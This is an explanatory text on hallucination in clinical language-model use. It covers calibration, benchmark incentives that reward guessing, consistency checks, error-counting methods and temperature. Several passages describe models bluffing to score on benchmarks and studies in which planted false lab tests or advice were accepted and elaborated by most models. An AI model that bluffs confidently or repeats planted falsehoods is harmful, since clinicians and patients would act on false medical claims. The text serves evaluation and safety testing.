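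Tone is the weakest of the three guides to a model's certainty. A model's tone comes from its training text, much of which states facts flatly, and from post-training. Precise details also make an answer sound confident. Kalai and colleagues note that a bluff about a date tends to be "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". An exact dose sounds confident in the same way, whatever probability the model assigned to it.

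A clinician using a chat window can see the tone of an answer and ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but usually needs a programming interface to see token probabilities. Some interfaces supply only part of them. When Pawar and colleagues requested the five most probable candidates for each token, GPT-5.4 returned only one.

### Calibration

A measure of confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain.

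A hospital can test stated confidence in the same way. It asks the model questions with known answers, requests a percentage with each reply, groups the replies by percentage and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose 50 replies came with "90%" and 40 of them were right. The observed share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so the model probably overstates its certainty. With only 20 such replies, 16 of them right, the interval would run from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell whether it does. Someone should also read each of the ten wrong replies among the 50, because a rule of accepting everything at 90% or above would have accepted them all.

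Good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. A model that attached "80%" to every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers would have the same percentage as its right ones. Kalai and colleagues give two more extreme cases, in which a model always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if every answer is false and 100% if every answer is true. For clinical use, the confidence measure also has to be lower for false answers than for true ones.

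Post-training can damage calibration. In 2023, OpenAI published charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, that compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters A to D with the share of answers that were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model towards replies that earn a reward. This fits the previous section's account of pretraining, in which miscalibration raises the quantity that training minimises. A reward for good replies need not penalise miscalibration. The charts cover one old model answering multiple-choice questions, so they are poor evidence about how a current chatbot behaves when it writes a paragraph about a drug such as warfarin.

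Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields, provides some later evidence. It reports calibration error, which measures how far models' estimates of their own accuracy are from the truth. According to Kalai and colleagues, who consulted its leaderboard in June 2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%, and all reported accuracies were below 30%. Those models have since been superseded, and the questions were chosen to be extremely hard. A model that is badly overconfident on them may or may not be reasonably calibrated on common drug interactions. A hospital can only find out by testing the model on the questions its staff ask.

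### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when its best answer is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still earns more on average when the chance is only 1%, so a model that always guesses will never score worse on average than one that sometimes abstains.

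A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs three points, the 30% guess has an expected score of $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$, and abstaining is better. In general, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of a 30% guess | Expected score of an 80% answer |
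|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering again raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

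Choosing $L$ is difficult because the harm depends on the error. A wrong telephone number for the clinic wastes a few minutes, whereas a missed warfarin interaction can cause a bleed. Even for one question, one error may be worse than the other. A false "no interaction" is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that overstating a lift's weight limit is worse than most small mistakes. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a test can check whether the model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

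"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

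Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, show this effect. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered slightly more of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did (20.6% against 16.0%), so it ranks first by accuracy despite its far higher error rate.

They then told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose about 6 points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered about another 62% of the questions and got fewer than one in ten of those right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

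Kalai and colleagues also argue that such tests cause models to keep guessing, because developers choose training data and methods that raise benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they measured how benchmarks treat abstention, not how developers responded to the scores. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower ordinary accuracy on SimpleQA than the previous model. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with error penalties and once without, and compare how often each version guessed.

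### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In the main experiment of the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty would make a hallucination remedy look better in evaluations. In February 2026, they put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

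The table shows the results when the prompt included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are the accuracies minus the published net scores, so rounding may shift them slightly.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Wrong as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 47%, 25% |
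| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 45%, 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, the check prevented 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones, which would be a good tradeoff in most clinical settings.

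Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt, at penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. With no penalty, there was no reason to abstain, so they changed the remedy to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The revised remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. The gain at zero penalty was only 0.01 to 0.02 points per question, but the remedy no longer lowered accuracy.

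Stating the penalty rule in the prompt also raised scores without the remedy. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the threshold increased in all but one comparison.

The models didn't abstain enough, however. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. The rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% certainty at a penalty of 3, and above 90% at a penalty of 9. A negative score means that the share of given answers that were right fell below that threshold. A clinician who adds "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" to a prompt may get fewer false answers, but shouldn't assume that 90% of the answers the model still gives are true.

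The experiment used default settings and did not equalise the models' costs, so it does not rank the four models fairly. Its questions were also short, obscure and mostly unlike those on a ward. A hospital can still use the method by putting the same clinical questions to a model at several stated confidence thresholds and checking whether the share of right answers among those given exceeds each threshold. This test, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, checks whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it for a percentage or needing access to token probabilities.

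### A public ranking that penalises errors

Some public tests already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, which the company Artificial Analysis uses for a published ranking of AI models. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention earns nothing. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

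When the test appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models made relatively few errors when they lacked the answer, while those of OpenAI and xAI answered more questions correctly. The latest scores from Artificial Analysis are much higher, at 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but only the third-highest index, so it must have given more wrong answers than the two models above it.

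The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one.

GPT-5.5's results show how much an error rate depends on its denominator. In April 2026, the model had the highest accuracy in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 57%, and an index of 20. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 86% (37 divided by 43). But only about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong (37 divided by 94). A buyer who reads "86%" as the chance that an answer is false overestimates that chance by more than a factor of two.

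A low hallucination rate can also mislead. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. It abstained on 99% of the questions it did not get right, but the rate doesn't measure how many it got right. A model that declines almost everything is little use to a clinician, so the hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy. Both figures also pool many subjects, so a good overall score may hide poor performance on drug interactions.

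### Asking the same question several times

A consistency check involves asking a model the same question several times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and looking for disagreement. The reasoning is that a model without a stored fact will spread its probability over several plausible answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The check doesn't require a reference answer or access to the model's internal calculations.

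Suppose five attempts at the question "How often should a patient with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate?" produce these replies:

- "Once a week."
- "Weekly."
- "One dose every seven days."
- "Every day."
- "Twice a week."

All five are worded differently, but the first three have the same meaning. A useful check therefore groups the replies by meaning before it counts them. Here the groups contain three, one and one replies, or shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Semantic entropy turns these shares into a single number:

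$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k .$$

$K$ is the number of groups and $\hat p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$. In the example,

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

If all five replies had meant "weekly", the entropy would be 0. If each had meant something different, it would be $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, the highest value possible with five replies. Comparing only the wording would also give 1.61, which would greatly overstate the disagreement. The user picks a threshold and sends any question with higher entropy to a person. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, someone would have to check the methotrexate question.

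Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that a reply's wording can be ignored when judging its accuracy. They sorted replies from Llama 2, an old model, by sentence template and found that the groups were about equally accurate. They estimate that checks using repeated answers take five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Their own method produces the repeated answers up to three times as fast by reusing calculations for passages the replies share. The two-answer check in the SimpleQA experiment takes less computation, since it needs only two answers and a comparison.

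Grouping replies by meaning can go wrong. Pawar and colleagues converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and counted two replies as the same if their similarity passed a threshold, between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the data. By this measure, "10 mg weekly" and "10 mg daily" may look nearly identical. For prescriptions, extracting the drug, dose and interval and comparing them directly would be safer.

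Disagreement doesn't always indicate an error either. One of the test questions was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Clinical guidelines also differ between countries, so a question about a course of antibiotics may produce several answers that are each correct in some country. Adding the country or the hospital to the question should remove some of this variation.

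### When a model repeats the same falsehood

The main weakness of consistency checks is that they measure agreement, not truth. If all five replies had been "Every day", the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as for five correct answers, and the check would have missed the dangerous dose. A model is especially likely to repeat an error it learned from its training text.

In tests, models often repeat a false answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, each model wrote two answers to a question and judged whether they agreed. Between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed this check were wrong, depending on the model.

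Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured the problem with ten replies per question, using seven collections of questions and tasks that included general knowledge, finance, reading handwritten cheques and summarising financial texts. When a model hallucinated, all ten replies fell into one group, giving a semantic entropy of zero, in 39% of cases for the ambiguous general questions and 99% for the financial summaries.

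The 99% probably exaggerates how often the models repeated the same false claim. The summaries were paragraphs about one text, so they were bound to be similar, and the threshold for treating them as the same was 0.90. For GPT-5.4, a related measure that uses degrees of similarity instead of sorting replies into groups did much better on these summaries, which suggests that the grouping missed differences between the replies. The measure lost this advantage with GPT-4.1-mini, so it is not a dependable replacement.

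Pawar and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven collections, so it was often no better than chance.

Token probabilities caught some of what semantic entropy missed. One detector, TopK, adds up two signs of doubt: how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for each token, and how much its average token probability varied between replies. With GPT-5.4, it scored between 0.56 and 0.81. But among hallucinations whose replies all fell into one group, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical sound answer. Both methods can miss a falsehood that the model repeats with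 high token probability.

A classifier trained on both kinds of evidence came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 comparisons across models and collections, and was close to the best method in most of the others. It needs examples, labelled true or false, from the setting where it will be used. Most collections had fewer than 200 usable items and one had only 30, and the leading method's margin of error always overlapped with that of at least one rival. Another language model, GPT-4.1, labelled the hallucinations by comparing answers with references, so some labels may be wrong.

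A hospital would also have to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle. When the detectors were allowed to flag 15% of sound answers instead of 5%, they caught many more hallucinations in three of the collections. The higher limit made little difference for the financial summaries or for questions about long documents. Those two tasks are more like summarising clinical notes than trivia questions are, but none of the collections was clinical.

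Raising the temperature makes a model's replies more varied, but this does not always expose more errors. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found opposite results in two collections of questions. For questions that require combining several facts, the average AUROC of the trained classifiers rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. For the ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

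The first result may have occurred because higher temperatures gave the classifiers more disagreement to work with. As the temperature rose, the share of multi-fact questions whose replies all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79%. The ambiguous questions showed no such pattern, and detection was best at the temperature where the replies agreed most often. Some of the variation in those replies arose because the questions had several acceptable answers, and more variation of that kind would not help to find false ones. A team planning a consistency check therefore needs to try several temperatures on its own labelled questions, including some on which the model makes the same error every time.

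## Counting false statements in clinical output

The discharge letter for the woman with pneumonia contained several errors, but one letter is not enough to decide whether a hospital may use the model. The hospital needs to know how often such letters contain errors and how many of those errors could hurt someone. Published rates vary too widely to answer this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. A hospital will usually have to count errors itself, and the published studies are most useful as examples of how to do this and what can go wrong.

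### Choosing the task and the unit

The count should use the model version, prompt and type of record that staff will use, because changing any of these can greatly change the result. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments on clinical notes with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, mostly using the same 25 mock consultations in general practice. With one prompt, the model produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 54.

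Results for two models from 2024 suggest that hallucination rates also depend on the medical subject. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested seven models on cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate, at 21.3% of responses, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest, at 62.7%. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* tested five systems on 50 cancer scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate there was only 8.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was the highest, at 10.0%. The small gap between the two models in oncology could be chance, but the difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro's two rates is far too large to be. The studies used different raters and tasks, so neither rate would predict the model's performance in a third specialty.

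The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted, which can be a sentence, a claim, a whole note or a patient's case. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of AI-written notes in an orthopaedic office, one of 68 notes, also 1.47%, contained a clear hallucination, a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. If both rates were given per note, the orthopaedic notes would look far safer.

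To convert a rate per sentence into a rate per note, let $q$ be the share of sentences that are false and $m$ the number of sentences in a note. If errors occur independently, the probability that a note contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m .$$

If 1.5% of sentences are false and each note has 50 sentences, about 53% of notes contain at least one false sentence ($1 - 0.985^{50} \approx 0.53$). The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged about 29 sentences, for which the same formula gives 35%.

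Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that misreads which drug the patient takes may also get the dose, the indication and the follow-up wrong. If 1.5% of sentences are false, a 50-sentence note contains 0.75 false sentences on average, however they are distributed. But if every affected note contained exactly three, only 25% of notes would be affected. A hospital should therefore count affected notes instead of relying on the formula.

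The error rate also changes if we count claims instead of sentences. "She takes warfarin 3 mg daily for atrial fibrillation" states a drug, a dose, an interval and a reason, which makes four claims. If only the dose is wrong, the whole sentence counts as false, but only one of its four claims does. Counting false claims is better for finding out which facts the model gets wrong, while counting notes with errors is better for estimating how many drafts someone will have to correct.

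Omissions need their own denominator because a missing fact has no sentence in the note. Asgari and colleagues counted them against the transcripts, where 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes left out. The notes averaged about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each, a ninefold difference. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the 1.47% for hallucinations because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

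### Deciding which statements are false

Someone then has to check whether each item is true. For a note or letter, the source record is enough to show whether a statement is supported. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors and had two of them compare every sentence of each note with the transcript. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. Checking treatment advice also requires an outside reference, such as a guideline or drug database, because the notes may contain nothing that contradicts a false sentence like "Clarithromycin does not affect warfarin."

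In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) avoided part of this work by fixing the right answers in advance. Of their 100 orthodontic questions, 45 name something that does not exist, so any substantive explanation of it must be unsupported. They checked the models' citations against PubMed and CrossRef, two databases of published work. This approach provides a ground truth with little effort, but only for errors that the tester thought of beforehand.

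Two clinicians will sometimes disagree about whether a statement is false, and a plain percentage of agreement can hide how often. Suppose each reviewer flags a random 2% of sentences. They will still agree on about 96% of sentences, simply because both leave nearly everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random reviewers have a kappa of 0. In the gastrointestinal study, raters initially disagreed on 81 of 1,876 responses, so they also agreed on about 96%. Hallucinations were much more common there, however, so chance explained much less of the agreement and kappa was 0.906, which is very good.

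Using another language model to do the labelling would save clinicians' time, which is expensive, but the model may mislabel hallucinations. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six openly available models with radiologists. Their agreement scores on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist. Stronger models may do better, but before relying on one, a hospital should compare its labels with those of the hospital's own clinicians on a sample that contains enough real errors.

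### Grading by possible harm

A list of errors is much more useful when clinicians grade each one by what would happen if nobody corrected it. Asgari and colleagues first sorted the hallucinations into four classes. The examples in the table come from the fictional pneumonia case, not from the study's notes.

| Class | Share of the 191 hallucinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the source contains no such information | 43% | A chest X-ray that nobody ordered |
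| Negation: the note denies a relevant fact | 30% | "No known drug allergies" |
| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | 17% | Her sister's diabetes recorded as hers |
| Causality: the note supplies a cause that nobody stated | 10% | "Pneumonia due to aspiration" |

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. By that test, 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors, and a hospital that counted only false statements would have missed them.

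For finer grading, they used a grid adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices, which combines the likelihood of an error with its consequence. Consequences range from "minor", such as brief inconvenience to one patient, to "catastrophic", such as several deaths. The death of one patient is "major", a much stronger meaning than in the earlier count. A rate of "major hallucinations" is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the definition used.

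Allaf and Ozcan argue that a simple hallucination rate gives every error the same weight, even though some are more dangerous than others. A clinician may waste an hour looking for an invented paper, but an invented treatment protocol could be used on a patient. They therefore assigned responses to clinical, operational or epistemic tiers of severity. A ward should ask for the rate in the clinical tier, because two models with the same overall rate could have very different rates there.

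### How much a small count can show

Rewording the prompts for one group of experiments reduced the number of major omissions from 61 to 0 in 25 notes. This is a striking improvement, but zero errors in 25 notes does not mean an error rate of zero. If a share $p$ of all such notes would contain a major omission, the probability of finding none in $n$ independent notes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this probability is still at least 5% satisfies

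$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. For 25 notes, it gives an upper limit of 12% (the exact figure is 11.3%), so as many as one in nine notes written with this prompt may still leave out something important. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of notes are affected, a hospital would need about 300 notes without such an error. Those notes should come from new consultations. Asgari and colleagues compared successive prompts on the same consultations, and a prompt refined on 25 cases will tend to do better on those cases than on new ones.

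Small counts make comparisons unreliable. In one comparison, a revised prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good and the five hallucinations fell between them at random, a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time.

The sample of 12,999 sentences is large, but the 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups, so it is not the error rate of any particular product. The experiment with the extracted facts contributed 54 of the 191 hallucinations, more than a quarter. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes and produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the company's own prompts served as the baseline, so an independent replication would be valuable.

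### Visit notes in ordinary use

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted errors in notes from real consultations, which are messier than mock ones. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* evaluated an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its figures describe a product from mid-2024.

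The physicians found hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). They used a separate category, "accidental inclusion", for errors such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and found these in 33 notes (9.3%). Such a statement is false and contradicts the conversation, so it would be a hallucination under most other definitions. Under those definitions, between 11.5% and 20.8% of the notes contained a hallucination, depending on how many of the 33 were also among the 41.

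Severity ran from 0, a negligible risk, to 5, a serious and imminent one. The examples show how physicians applied the scale:

- At 2, the note reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram.
- At 3, it wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone.
- At 4, it told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.
- At 5, it told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, which was also wrong.

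Nine notes (2.5%) contained a hallucination rated 4 or 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%, and the true uncertainty is wider because each physician rated a batch of notes. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error of any type rated 4 or 5. The published counts seem to treat a severity of 0 as "no concerns", although the examples at that level include advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave, so the 11.5% may leave out some harmless hallucinations.

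More seriously, the physicians judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours afterwards, and no second reader checked the notes against a recording. A physician who has seen a dozen patients since may not notice an invented detail that sounds right, so the count is probably too low. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and says independent validation is difficult because the products are proprietary. But a hospital can compare the output with recordings, if patients consent to them, without knowing how the product works.

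Some errors are obvious enough that almost any review would catch them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic whose Dutch-language scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The same scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That line looks like something a doctor might write, and a cardiologist who signed it would be giving advice on another specialty's treatment.

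Surveys measure the share of users who have noticed hallucinations, which can be much higher than the share of notes that contain them. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those staff reported them as frequent. Even if only 1% of notes contained a noticeable hallucination, about 47% of users would have seen at least one after 63 notes each. The clinician survey by Kim and colleagues has the same limitation, so their benchmark of models' answers is a better source for error rates.

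### Planting a false detail on purpose

The highest rates come from studies in which researchers put a falsehood into the prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* and had physicians validate them. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. For example, a case might mention a raised level of "serum velatrin", which does not exist. If a model explained what the raised level meant, the researchers would count a hallucination.

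The study tested six models under three conditions: default settings, a prompt with a warning, and a temperature of zero. Each model produced 300 outputs in each condition, for a total of 5,400. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the short versions were slightly more likely to produce hallucinations.

Omar and colleagues report error rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. That range can't include the prompts with a warning, because the warning lowered the mean across all six models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. A researcher quoted there says the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the mean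 fell by only a third. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

The preprint *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, however, its rate fell to 7.67%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 could evidently avoid accepting the invented details, but usually did so only when the prompt included the warning. For a hospital using either model, adding the warning would have mattered much more than the choice between the two.

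A larger study from the same institution used more realistic documents. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. They ran more than a million prompts through nine models, which often repeated the false advice. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, suggests that the models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. If so, they would be especially likely to copy a confidently worded error from a colleague's letter into the next document.

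Removing information can have a similar effect. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical questions without the accompanying images. The models made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases, using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group.

### Why one model can have very different rates

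Differences between models can't explain most of the spread in reported rates, because the rates for GPT-5 alone vary widely. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports a very low rate for ordinary medical questions, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports a very high one for interpreting scans.

| Test | GPT-5 | Earlier OpenAI model |
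|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, with GPT-5's longer reasoning switched on | 1.6% | 15.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Cases with a planted false detail and a warning | 7.67% | 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Scans for which the model reported at least one finding that was not there | 60% | 46.8% (GPT-4V) |
| Cases with a planted false detail and no warning | 65% | 53% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-5 did better than its predecessor on the first two tests and worse on the other two. It was released in 2025 and is the newest model named for any of these clinical rates. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, but a hospital considering one of them has no comparable published rate for it.

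The planted-detail rates are high largely because every case contains a trap. They measure susceptibility: how often the model accepts a false detail when it meets one. The frequency of errors in daily work also depends on how often false details turn up. Let $f$ be the share of prompts that contain one, $s$ the rate at which the model accepts it, and $b$ the error rate on all other prompts. Then

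$$\text{overall error rate} = f s + (1-f)\,b .$$

If 2% of the letters reaching a clinic contain a false detail, and we use GPT-5's 65% for $s$ and 1.6% for $b$, the overall rate is about 2.9%. If 20% of the letters do, it is about 14%. The 1.6% comes from a different task and setting, so these results only illustrate the calculation, but they show why a susceptible model poses a greater risk in a clinic with unreliable incoming records.

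A pharmacist can estimate $f$ by checking a sample of incoming letters against the patients' records. The hospital can measure $s$ by planting false details in copies of its own documents and testing the model with and without a warning in the prompt. The test should also include rare but real conditions and laboratory tests. Otherwise, a model that queried every unfamiliar term would get a perfect score, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore its queries.

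## What the temperature setting does to an answer

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference to how often the models accepted false details that Omar and colleagues had planted in patient cases. Many people would expect it to help because they assume a less random answer is more accurate. The formula behind the setting shows when lowering the temperature does improve accuracy.

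### From scores to probabilities

At each step a model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, and a higher one makes the token more likely. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

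The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, start from the model's ordinary probabilities $p_i$ instead of its scores. Their version amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

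Temperature changes each token's probability by raising it to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Below 1, the power is greater than 1, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the most likely token gains. Near 0, that token has almost all the probability. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. (Fastowski and colleagues used 0.0001 instead.) Above 1, the probabilities move closer together. At an extremely high temperature, every token in the vocabulary would be about equally likely, so the text would be gibberish.

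Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so if the right token is in second place at one temperature, it is in second place at all of them.

### Three candidate doses

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the starting dose of a drug, and the model has written "The starting dose is". It now gives 5 mg a probability of 60%, 10 mg 30% and 20 mg 10%. (The numbers are invented, and each dose is treated as a single token.) At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 1/0.5 = 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

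| Temperature | 5 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

If 5 mg is the right answer, errors rise with temperature. Greedy decoding makes no errors, while sampling is wrong 22% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 40% at 1 and 48% at 1.5. People who recommend a low temperature for medical work have this case in mind.

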